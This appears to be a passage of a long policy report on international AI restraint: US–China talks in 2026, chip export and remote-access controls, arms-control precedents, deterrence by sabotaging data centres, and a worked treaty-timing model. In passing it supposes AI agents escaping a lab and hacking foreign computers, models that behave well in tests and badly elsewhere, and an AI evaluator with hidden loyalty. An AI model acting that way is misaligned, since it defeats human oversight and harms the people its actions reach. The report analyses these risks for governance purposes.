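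Rival states could also check facts about each other's AI development without revealing methods. Inspectors might confirm how much compute a training run used, or that a model passed tests both sides had chosen, while the code stayed inside a sealed system. Such checks suit a numerical limit better than a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe. To judge whether a company can control a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, an evaluator may need to know how the company trained it. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems might one day read the secret material and report only a verdict. Both governments would then have to trust the same AI evaluator, and a flaw or hidden loyalty in it could affect every decision.

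A halt without approvals avoids the secrecy problem, because inspectors only have to establish that no large training runs are happening. The halt treaty mostly works this way. It does require all the code and data for runs between its two limits, but those runs would be far smaller than today's frontier runs and could use only techniques on an approved list, so they would reveal fewer valuable secrets. However, the treaty has no workable method for approving larger runs, so it only postpones the secrecy problem until the countries want to resume.

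The conditional treaty faces the problem directly because its auditors would examine frontier models, security and management. It could work among allies who already share intelligence. For the United States and China, a more realistic version might have each country's institute audit its own companies while the other country checked only compute and test results. Each government would then rely partly on the honesty of its rival's regulator, so this version would suit moderate risks better than the steps that could end in disaster.

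### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China talked about AI repeatedly in the last months of 2026, but nothing they have announced limits its development. At a White House summit on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The next day, as Axios reported, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese computers, for example, an incident channel could stop China from mistaking the accident for an attack, but neither government would learn through it what the other is training.

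The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not what the word meant. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a more specific result, that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

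The military understanding restricts how armed forces use AI, so a country could honour it fully while training ever more capable models. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese account is also vaguer than Bessent's. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. His statement could cover much more than weapons, but it doesn't commit either country to any specific action.

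Trump's remarks suggest that he is unlikely to accept an expensive slowdown. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. The halt treaty's drafters admit that it would hurt industry and financial markets, so he would probably reject it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

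The talks look better as a beginning. Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty that starts with joint declarations and continues with secure channels between officials, yearly confidential reports on high-consequence systems, and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits come only after that. The two governments now have declarations and a channel, and Bessent has said they expect to exchange testing methods. Advance notice of training runs would be a useful next step because each side could compare the other's notices with its own intelligence, though it would not slow anyone down.

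### What the record of arms control supports

Sceptics doubt that rival states will keep an agreement that goes against their interests and that they can't fully verify. They also see no precedent for giving up a technology as valuable as AI. The history of arms control is stronger evidence against these doubts for agreements on chips than for agreements on research.

States have repeatedly accepted limits on weapons that their rivals could count. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to retire more than 4,000 warheads. For 13 years, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let inspectors outside former missile factories weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A data centre that uses thousands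 of AI chips is easier to find than a single warhead, although the chips themselves are smaller than missiles.

Inspectors also work inside sensitive civilian sites. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has placed over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material. This shows that continuous monitoring across many countries is practical. But most states under full safeguards are not nuclear-armed great powers, whereas an AI treaty would have to monitor the two strongest countries most closely.

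The nearest precedent for an agreement to limit research is the Biological Weapons Convention, and it is discouraging. The convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons. Algorithmic research resembles biological weapons research more than missile production, because researchers can do important work at small sites and civilian research provides cover. However, AI researchers still need a lot of compute to test ideas at scale, which leaves a clue that biological research doesn't.

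States have also largely refrained from using some technologies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and no country is known to have stationed any there. In 1995, governments banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people, before armies had adopted them widely. Neither technology was expected to create nearly as much wealth as AI. A closer parallel is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique of great scientific and commercial value. The restrictions were temporary and partial, and regulators relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. But military rivalry did not drive that field, and the scientists wanted the limits.

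Scher and colleagues use precedents to show that governments can adopt such measures, but say this doesn't prove the measures would work for AI. The NPT has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb outside it and North Korea got it after leaving. That is a good result for nuclear weapons, but a similar result for superintelligence would be a failure if a single project anywhere could endanger everyone.

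The point about self-interest depends on what governments believe. If leaders regard an uncontrolled superintelligence as a threat to themselves, they may be in a stag hunt, where verification serves mainly to reassure them. If they think the winner will simply gain power, sceptics are right to expect cheating. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he sees AI partly as a contest for power, though his interest in guardrails suggests that this isn't his whole view.

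Even successful treaties end. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, which lapsed two years later. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. Missile production takes years to rebuild, so withdrawal gave the other side time to respond, but a country that kept its chips could resume AI training almost at once. An AI agreement therefore needs stronger exit rules than these treaties had. The halt treaty's dismantling requirement and Plan A's kill switches are attempts to provide them, though neither has a close historical precedent.

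Negotiations could also take too long. START followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. At that pace, talks that began in 2027 would produce a treaty in 2036, long after members of the AI Futures Project expect companies to prefer AI to all their human programmers. But governments can move faster when they agree on a simple number. In 1974, American and Soviet negotiators settled on a limit of 150 kilotons for underground nuclear tests after about a month of technical talks. The treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, partly because the United States doubted that it could verify the size of Soviet explosions, but from 1976 both countries said they would observe the limit. Rival governments could likewise announce a cap on declared training runs and put it into effect while they build the inspection system.

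## Restraint that one state imposes on another

A government can slow a rival's AI development even if the rival won't sign an agreement. It can refuse to sell the rival chips and the machines that make them, stop it from renting chips abroad, keep it from copying models, or threaten to sabotage its largest projects. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and, since November 2026, rented computing power. Neither country has announced a policy of sabotaging the other's AI projects, but the idea has prominent advocates.

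### Chips and the machines that make them

Export controls on chips slow a rival's AI development because a developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers. Controls on chip-making equipment take longer to work, because they only stop the rival from making its own replacements for the chips it can't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls, has used both kinds of control since October 2022. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims of the 2024 rules as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

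A year later, Trump loosened the controls. He said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. Trump left Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips out of the deal. In Shenzhen he again seemed to want to separate the most sophisticated chips from the less advanced ones that companies may sell, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

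Companies asked for permission to sell China 3.4 million chips under this policy, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025. Tencent could buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms.

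Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* points out that the records list the approved orders as "not shipped". Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, then said in November that it had stopped shipping. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter, because China restricts imports to push its companies towards domestic chips. Chinese import policy may be limiting Chinese developers' access to the H200 as much as American export policy is.

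### Rented chips and copied models

A Chinese company can also train on chips that never enter China. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He added in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024. At the time, BIS guidance treated selling computing power as a service outside its rules, because the customer received no goods, software or technology.

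A rule that BIS announced on 16 November 2026, and put into effect three days later, now requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, or roughly 760 H200s.

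A company that rented just under the limit and ran the chips at half their theoretical 16-bit speed would need about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the halt treaty would ban training. It could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about four months, but would need more than eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore hinders frontier training runs but allows smaller ones. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a company might rent smaller amounts from several unlinked ones for experiments.

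BIS now also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to measure the rule's effect.

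BIS will review applications case by case, so much depends on how it handles them. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If all 879,000 approved chips were delivered, they would provide over a thousand times the computing power that the new rule lets one data centre rent to a Chinese company without a licence.

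The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to control remote computing, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but BIS did not wait for it to become law before issuing the rule.

None of this stops distillation. Developers can make it harder by checking who their customers are, looking for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, and hiding a model's intermediate reasoning. These measures are the least provocative way to slow a rival, since they withhold only the defender's own work. But they can't stop a rival's own research, and companies have to balance them against selling access to honest customers. In the same November rule, BIS formally removed a control on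 exporting model weights, part of a Biden-era framework that it had already said it would not enforce.

### Effects and retaliation

The effect of the controls on Chinese AI is hard to isolate because the rules have changed repeatedly and enforcement has been uneven. Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months, but that doesn't show how large the gap would have been without the controls. The controls hurt DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, but didn't keep it from building a competitive model. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and that BIS restricted in 2023.

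Analysts and officials disagree about selling the H200 to China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. Kessler defended controlled sales as good for American technology. Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review and called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the approved chips were for companies designated as military firms.

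Part of this dispute is about timing. Selling US chips to China gives its developers more computing power within months. Keeping the chips out protects the market for Chinese chipmakers, which may make them stronger, but over many years. For a slowdown planned to last two or three years, the added computing power matters more. Huang's argument is also weaker now that Beijing itself restricts H200 imports, which gives Chinese chipmakers some protection whatever Washington allows.

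In response to the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China can retaliate by restricting rare earths and other critical minerals. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and the trade truce between the two countries needs renewal by 10 January. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, advises Beijing to negotiate rather than impose new restrictions on rare earths, because these would wreck the truce.

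### Why slowing a rival is not enough

Suppose export controls cut China's pace to two-thirds of full speed while American companies carry on as before. Over two years, an eight-month American lead grows to 16 months. But American developers still build dangerous AI as soon as they would have without the controls, so they have no more time for safety work. If they lose control of it, China's slower progress does not prevent the harm.

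Controls contribute to capability restraint only when the stronger side slows down too. In terms of the lead budget described earlier, they slow the rival and so let the leader hold back for longer. A government that wants controls for this purpose should say how it will use the extra months. If it doesn't, companies will probably use them to move further ahead, and China will reasonably conclude that the aim is to win.

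### Gaining a lead and then offering terms

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) proposes an "entente" strategy for democracies. A coalition of them would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more of the world joined, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing.

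Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead over China and protect its secrets, so that it could give up some of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment. Once it was clear that China would lose, the United States would offer it a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. Aschenbrenner thought China would have little reason to accept such a deal before then.

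This strategy has advantages over an immediate treaty. It doesn't require rivals to trust each other at the start, and a country with a long lead can slow down without losing it. The coalition could also write safety rules for every country that wanted its technology.

However, the coalition would have to know that it was well ahead of its rivals, including any secret Chinese project. It would also have to protect its models, because one theft could erase the lead just before the coalition made its offer. And it would have to gain military superiority before China decided to use force to stop it. China can anticipate this strategy because Amodei and Aschenbrenner published it.

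The coalition also has to develop AI quickly to gain the lead, but the strategy reduces total risk only if the coalition then slows down before its own models become too dangerous. Leaders who had just won a race might find reasons to keep going. If the lead lasted, they would also hold the kind of concentrated power that worries many critics of restraint.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then openly attack power supplies or even bomb data centres. Since each state would expect this, none would make such a bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They consider it both a description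 of the existing situation and a policy, and suggest making it more stable by clarifying what each side would do and building data centres away from cities.

Unlike export controls, this threat could hold back both countries. Its success depends on when a state would rather attack than wait. Patell and Guest model that choice in an appendix to their paper on reassuring rivals. In their model, a rival can attack at cost *C*, or wait and risk a loss *V* if the leader uses its AI to destroy it as an independent state. They assume that an attack always works. Suppose instead that it works with probability *s*, and that waiting ends in destruction with probability *w*. The rival should then attack if

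*s* × *w* × *V* > *C*.

If an attack is certain to work and the rival would lose a tenth as much from attacking as from losing the state, it should attack once it puts *w* above 10%. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold is 20%. If the rival would lose only a fiftieth of *V* from covert sabotage, sabotage makes sense at a much lower *w*, so states may sabotage each other long before they would consider war.

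The timing of the attack depends on detection. Spies and satellites can find a large data centre, but they may not reveal that the models inside it have begun to improve their successors quickly. An attacker that misjudged this could start a war over an ordinary product, or strike after the developer had copied its best model elsewhere. This uncertainty could deter a cautious government from racing, but it could also lead a frightened one to strike too soon.

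Defenders can also limit the damage. Developers save copies of a model during training, so cutting the power to a data centre might delay them by days or weeks, and destroying the building would not destroy copies stored elsewhere. The attacker would have to keep attacking to hold back a determined rival for years. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium, and in 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

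Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both have them. An open attack on a data centre would kill people and might bring a military response. A covert attack is less likely to provoke one, but the threat of covert attack is a weak deterrent because nobody can see it carried out. If a faulty cooling system shut down a training cluster during a crisis, the cluster's owner might also blame the other country.

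Patell and Guest note that experts differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider it most likely. But Patell and Guest suggest in a footnote that hacking groups such as Volt Typhoon, which American agencies have linked to China, may already be able to sabotage important military data centres by cutting their power.

Even if the threat of sabotage worked perfectly, it would mainly deter a sudden attempt to gain dominance. Two countries could advance towards dangerous AI at the same pace without either having a reason to attack. They would need to agree on a limit to hold back that progress, and a shared fear of sabotage might motivate them to negotiate one.

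### Making a leader's promises believable

A leading country could also reduce the danger of attack by making its rival less afraid of what would follow if the leader won. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its rivals' survival. The earlier formula shows why an imperfect promise might be enough. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give a country decisive power, a 50% chance that the United States would then get that power first, and a 40% chance that it would use the power to destroy the Chinese state. The total risk is 10%. If American assurances cut the 40% to 20%, the total risk falls to 5%, which is below the threshold for open attack in the first example but above the 2% at which cheap covert sabotage makes sense.

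Patell and Guest identify two reasons for China to doubt such a promise. Penalties that would restrain the United States today might have little effect once AI had made it far richer and stronger. American intentions could also change with an election, or as total dominance came within reach.

Suppose an aggressive American government valued dominance at 100 and would lose 20 in reputation by breaking a promise. It would still gain 80 by breaking the promise, so the promise wouldn't restrain it. Spending 20 in advance to look sincere wouldn't help either, because the money would be gone whether or not the government kept its word. An aggressive government would gladly spend that money to avoid an attack until it was strong enough to ignore one.

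To deter a government from breaking a promise, the penalty has to exceed the gain and depend on what the government does later. If the United States put assets worth more than that gain in escrow with a third party and would lose them by breaking its promise, even an aggressive government would do better to keep the promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the asset. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. But nobody knows what dominance would be worth, and an American government with overwhelming power might capture the chips before the host could react.

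They consider several other measures, some of which need technology that doesn't exist yet.

| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | Models refuse to help attack another state's survival | Users can get around refusals, and retraining can remove them cheaply |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | A president finds it harder to break the promise alone | Congress might approve, or learn too late |
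| Weapons that work only in response to an attack | The country can't use them to strike first | The operator might deceive the weapons or build others without the limits |
| Automatic disabling of important American assets after a first strike | Breaking the promise carries an immediate penalty | False evidence could trigger it, and replacements might lack the mechanism |

A rival would also have to verify that the models it knew about had the promised limits and that no secret models existed. Even a model that refused to design weapons could help with general research that others then turned into weapons, or build a successor without the limits. Some assurances could backfire. For example, if the Pentagon published rules for AI-designed superweapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close.

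Patell and Guest conclude that it would be very difficult to reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain decisive power and abuse it. They are more hopeful about a rival that is uncertain, because several weak measures together might keep it from attacking. They concede that the United States would be very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today. A credible promise not to abuse power also would not address the risk of accidents. China could believe that America would never attack it and still fear that an American company would lose control of its AI.

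### When pressure helps an agreement

Pressure can make a rival more willing to sign by worsening its prospects without an agreement. But the stronger side has less reason to make concessions as its own prospects improve. The earlier worked example, with a rival's victory worth nothing, can show both effects. In that example, winning the race was worth 0.5 because racing carried a 50% risk of extinction, and mutual restraint cut that risk to 10%. Suppose the two sides would divide the shared order into shares that add up to 1.

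| Weaker side's chance of winning the race | Smallest share it would accept | Smallest share the stronger side would accept | Trust the weaker side needs in the best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 38% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.42 | 24% |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.50 | 11% |

The last column shows how confident the weaker side must be that the stronger side will keep its promise, if a broken promise would leave the weaker side with nothing. Pressure lowers the confidence required. But the weaker side may also trust the stronger side less as the gap between them grows, because a much stronger state can break a promise more safely.

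The two sides' smallest acceptable shares add up to 0.56 in every row, so pressure affects only which side gets the better terms. The room for a deal comes from the reduced risk of extinction. If neither side believed in that risk, the shares would add up to 1, and pressure could not produce a deal that left both better off.

A weaker side that can sabotage its rival will also demand a larger share. With a 10% chance of winning, it would accept a share of 0.06. If an attack costing 0.1 could restore even odds, it would refuse anything below 0.17. A coalition that offered too small a share could therefore provoke the attack it was trying to make pointless.

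A rival has a reason to sign only if signing brings relief it couldn't get otherwise. The United States relaxed its H200 controls in return for a tariff and other conditions, none of which limited Chinese AI training. In November 2025, after trade talks, it also suspended for a year a rule extending its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). China therefore has reason to think it can get controls eased through trade bargaining, without slowing its AI development.

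Chip controls that Washington would never lift are a poor bargaining tool, because China would gain nothing by agreeing to limit AI development. They would also give China more reason to make its own chips, and American leverage will shrink as it succeeds. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says the incoming Democratic majorities are likely to push for stricter controls. If Congress writes those controls into law, it could make them more useful in negotiations by letting the president ease them only in return for verified limits on AI development.

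## Fitting the levels together

A design that joins the levels has to give each set of actors a tool that somebody can enforce.

| Actors | Fitting tool | Who enforces it | What they check | How long it can last | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its own pause or if-then commitment | Its managers and board | Its training runs and safeguards | Weeks so far, at most as long as its lead | It judges itself and resumes under pressure |
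| Several companies | Common tests, embedded evaluators, joint delays if competition law allows | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Test results, use of compute, release dates | Until a member leaves or an outsider catches up | A member defects, or customers sue |
| Companies under one state | Approval before training, or one of the four national options | A regulator and the courts | Compute, safety cases, internal use of models | About a year if a foreign rival races on | The industry captures the regulator, or the rival catches up |
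| Allied states | Common licensing rules and chip controls | Each government, through access to its market and chips | Whether every member applies the same standard | As long as members' interests agree and outsiders are behind | Development moves to the laxest member |
| Rival states | A mutual limit on training, with inspection | Each side, by threatening to resume or retaliate | Chips, data centres, large training runs | A few years, perhaps longer | A secret project, or withdrawal |
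| States outside any agreement | Chip controls, sanctions, offers of access | The members of the agreement | Chip shipments, rented compute, new data centres | Until they make enough chips or need fewer | Smuggling, or escalation to force |

Measures that take effect quickly can restrain development while slower ones are being arranged. A company can pause within days, but the pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks. A national law may take a year to pass and could then last about another year despite competition from a foreign rival. A treaty could last several years but would probably take longest to arrange. If one measure ends before the next is ready, companies and countries go back to racing, probably with a smaller lead than they started with.

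Allied states are the easiest foreign partners to add. Carlsmith thinks the kind of regulation that works inside one country could plausibly work among its close allies too. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, sees a trade-off when countries regulate separately, between fragmentation, where companies face different rules in different countries, and regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to wherever the rules suit them. Countries with similar interests may therefore form clubs with common rules. But Lancieri expects resistance even to these, because governments also use regulation to promote their own industries.

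### National rules first or a treaty first

AI Futures Project would start with national rules and extend them abroad as early as possible. A government can impose national rules without another country's consent, its officials gain practice by doing so, and China might follow.

The group hadn't always put them in this order. Plan A, its scenario for a US–China deal, puts the deal before serious domestic regulation. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, says in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he now wishes they had done this differently. Richard Ngo partly persuaded him by arguing that domestic issues might shape each country's AI policy more than the race does. Kokotajlo came to think that opening with a verified deal "concedes too much" because it accepts that no country will regulate unless its rival does, although many Americans already want strict rules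 whatever other countries do.

The low odds of a treaty are another reason to start at home. Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%. On those numbers, restraint that depends on a treaty has at least an 80% chance of never happening. The group behind Plan A has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments and companies. The players quite often agree to shut down AI worldwide, but usually too late, for instance after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue. The games are weak evidence of what real governments would do, because they were designed by people who already fear this outcome, but they illustrate the risk of waiting for an international agreement.

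In testimony to Canadian legislators, published by openparliament.ca, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute recommends an even more modest start with child safety, on which he says about 95% of American Republicans and Democrats agree. Once there is a precedent for treating AI like any other industry, legislators could add standards against models that teach terrorists to make biological weapons or that could overthrow a government. A child-safety law may well be the easiest first law to pass, but it would apply to the products companies sell, so legislators would still have to take the harder step of regulating which models companies train.

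David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues for a treaty in *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it*. Politics aside, he considers international competition the main obstacle to meaningful regulation, and one country regulating alone would not remove it. He also thinks a complete stop would be easier to enforce than an agreement that lets some AI development continue.

Under an agreement of that kind, each side has to know what the other's chips are doing as well as where they are. A country could cheat by splitting a forbidden task into queries that each look permissible. The two sides would also have to agree on safety tests, and each would prefer tests that favour its own models. Above all, there would be little time to respond to a breach, because a country that kept its chips and models could put them to forbidden use within days. A country that had dismantled its chip supply chain would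 need years to rebuild it, which leaves time to negotiate.

These are good reasons to prefer a simple treaty to a complicated one, but a country could still pass national rules this year and negotiate a complete stop later. Krueger's claim about competition is relevant to which should come first, and recent laws partly support it. The EU, California and New York all regulated AI during the race, but none of them requires approval before a company trains a frontier model. The race has left room for rules on safety plans and incident reports, but much less for rules on pace.

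In practice, the disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that might last decades, describe their treaty as an end goal and lay out stages leading up to it. Most of these people could therefore support a national law now. They would still disagree about whether such a law would make a treaty more likely or let politicians feel they had dealt with the problem.

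### What changes when a national rule goes abroad

AI Futures Project estimates that extending a rule to a rival state could lengthen a delay from about a year to several years or even decades. Governments could then take the time to set up the more difficult systems, such as a ceiling on assessed risk, and correct their mistakes.

Governments acting together could also aim for a lower level of risk. A national regulator controls only its own country's companies, so it can't know how much safety it can demand before a less careful foreign rival overtakes them. AI Futures Project would therefore set the American ceiling at whatever the United States could achieve alone. Under an agreement that covered every leading developer, governments could base the ceiling on the danger itself.

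A rule takes longer to set up when it involves more parties. The American government can choose its own auditors, but two rival governments have to agree on theirs. Even a simple pause may disrupt more when it is international. At home, a regulator can let companies go on serving customers while auditors confirm that nobody is training models. Without preparation, two rivals might not trust each other's auditors to do this, and each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

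Devices that restrict a data centre to running finished models would avoid that. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Paying for this hardware before there is a treaty would make sense, since without it the first months of an agreement could be the most expensive.

The checks also have to be stronger, because the inspected party may have an intelligence service. Kokotajlo worries that if inspectors came once a month, a developer could do forbidden work between visits, or pass it off as harmless alignment research. He would prefer training centres to publish their activity as it happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments could look for violations. This would catch more cheating than a small team of inspectors, though the leader would have to give up its secrets.

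Badly enforced export controls can make these checks harder. A government can prove it is keeping to a limit only if it can account for its own chips. If smugglers have brought thousands of chips into China, Beijing may not know where they are, and Washington would have no way to tell whether Beijing had lost track of them or was hiding a secret project. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. A government that wants both pressure now and a treaty later has particular reason to stop smuggling.

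The more a small project can do with hidden chips, the more dangerous those chips are. Kokotajlo points out that if a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies could get there in a few months, since they have far more compute. Someone who fears hidden projects should therefore fear the open race even more. This is a good answer to people who would rather keep racing than risk being cheated, though it doesn't make hidden projects easier to find.

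### What a negotiator can sign

A government that wants such an agreement also needs domestic support for it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes many international negotiations as two-level games. At the national level, domestic groups press their government for policies they like, and politicians build coalitions among them. At the international level, governments try to satisfy those groups while limiting the harm from events abroad. A leader has to play both games at once, and a move that helps in one may hurt in the other.

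A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements its domestic groups would accept. Negotiators can reach a lasting agreement only where their countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose a treaty would hold both countries to the same pace of AI development. The US Senate would ratify any pace of at least 40% of full speed, and China's leaders would accept anything up to 60%. The negotiators can settle on any pace in between. If an election then raises the American minimum to 70%, no acceptable treaty remains, even if both negotiators still want one and the danger has not changed.

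The American win-set is likely to be small, because a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 vote, that is 67, which neither party can reach alone. The president could avoid the vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor could then cancel it just as easily.

Putnam's main example is more encouraging. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised extra government stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to remove price controls on domestic oil. The governments did almost everything they had agreed to do. In each country, a faction inside the government already wanted the policy but was too weak to get it adopted until foreign pressure helped. American negotiators sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder. Putnam concludes that the deal needed both foreign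 pressure and domestic support.

An AI agreement would likewise need influential people in Washington and Beijing who already want restraint for their own reasons. They are easy to find in the United States, among the employees who signed the July letter and the sponsors of the bills. Outsiders know much less about Beijing. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and expect time to be on their side, though either view could change. Bonn was also an easier case, because the governments were allies and none could gain a decisive military advantage by cheating.

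A national rule affects both countries' win-sets because it changes what happens if the talks fail. If American companies are already working at half speed, a treaty that holds both countries to half speed would slow their Chinese competitors without slowing them any further. The American companies would have a reason to lobby for the treaty, although they might lobby to repeal the national rule instead. China would have less reason to sign, because it already has the American slowdown and the treaty would require it to slow down too.

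### A worked design

Suppose the United States leads China by eight months and needs 18 months to negotiate a treaty and put it into effect. China's pace is two-thirds of full speed plus one-third of the American pace, because its developers copy American work. This is the same straight-line assumption as in the earlier discussion of the lead budget. If *p* is the American pace, the lead shrinks each month by

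(2/3 + *p*/3) − *p* = (2/3)(1 − *p*) months.

The table shows what is left of the lead when the treaty takes effect.

| American pace | Lead lost each month | Lead runs out after | Lead left at 18 months | Delay gained by 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | 0.67 months | 12 months | None | 12 months |
| A quarter | 0.5 months | 16 months | None | 12 months |
| A third | 0.44 months | 18 months | None | 12 months |
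| Half | 0.33 months | 24 months | 2 months | 9 months |
| Three-quarters | 0.17 months | 48 months | 5 months | 4.5 months |

A full halt would use up the United States' lead in 12 months. China would then have caught up, and the United States would have to race it for the six months before the treaty. If the United States instead continued development at half pace, the slowdown could last 24 months, so the treaty would arrive while it still had a two-month lead. This is more secure, but it delays development by three months less than a full halt.

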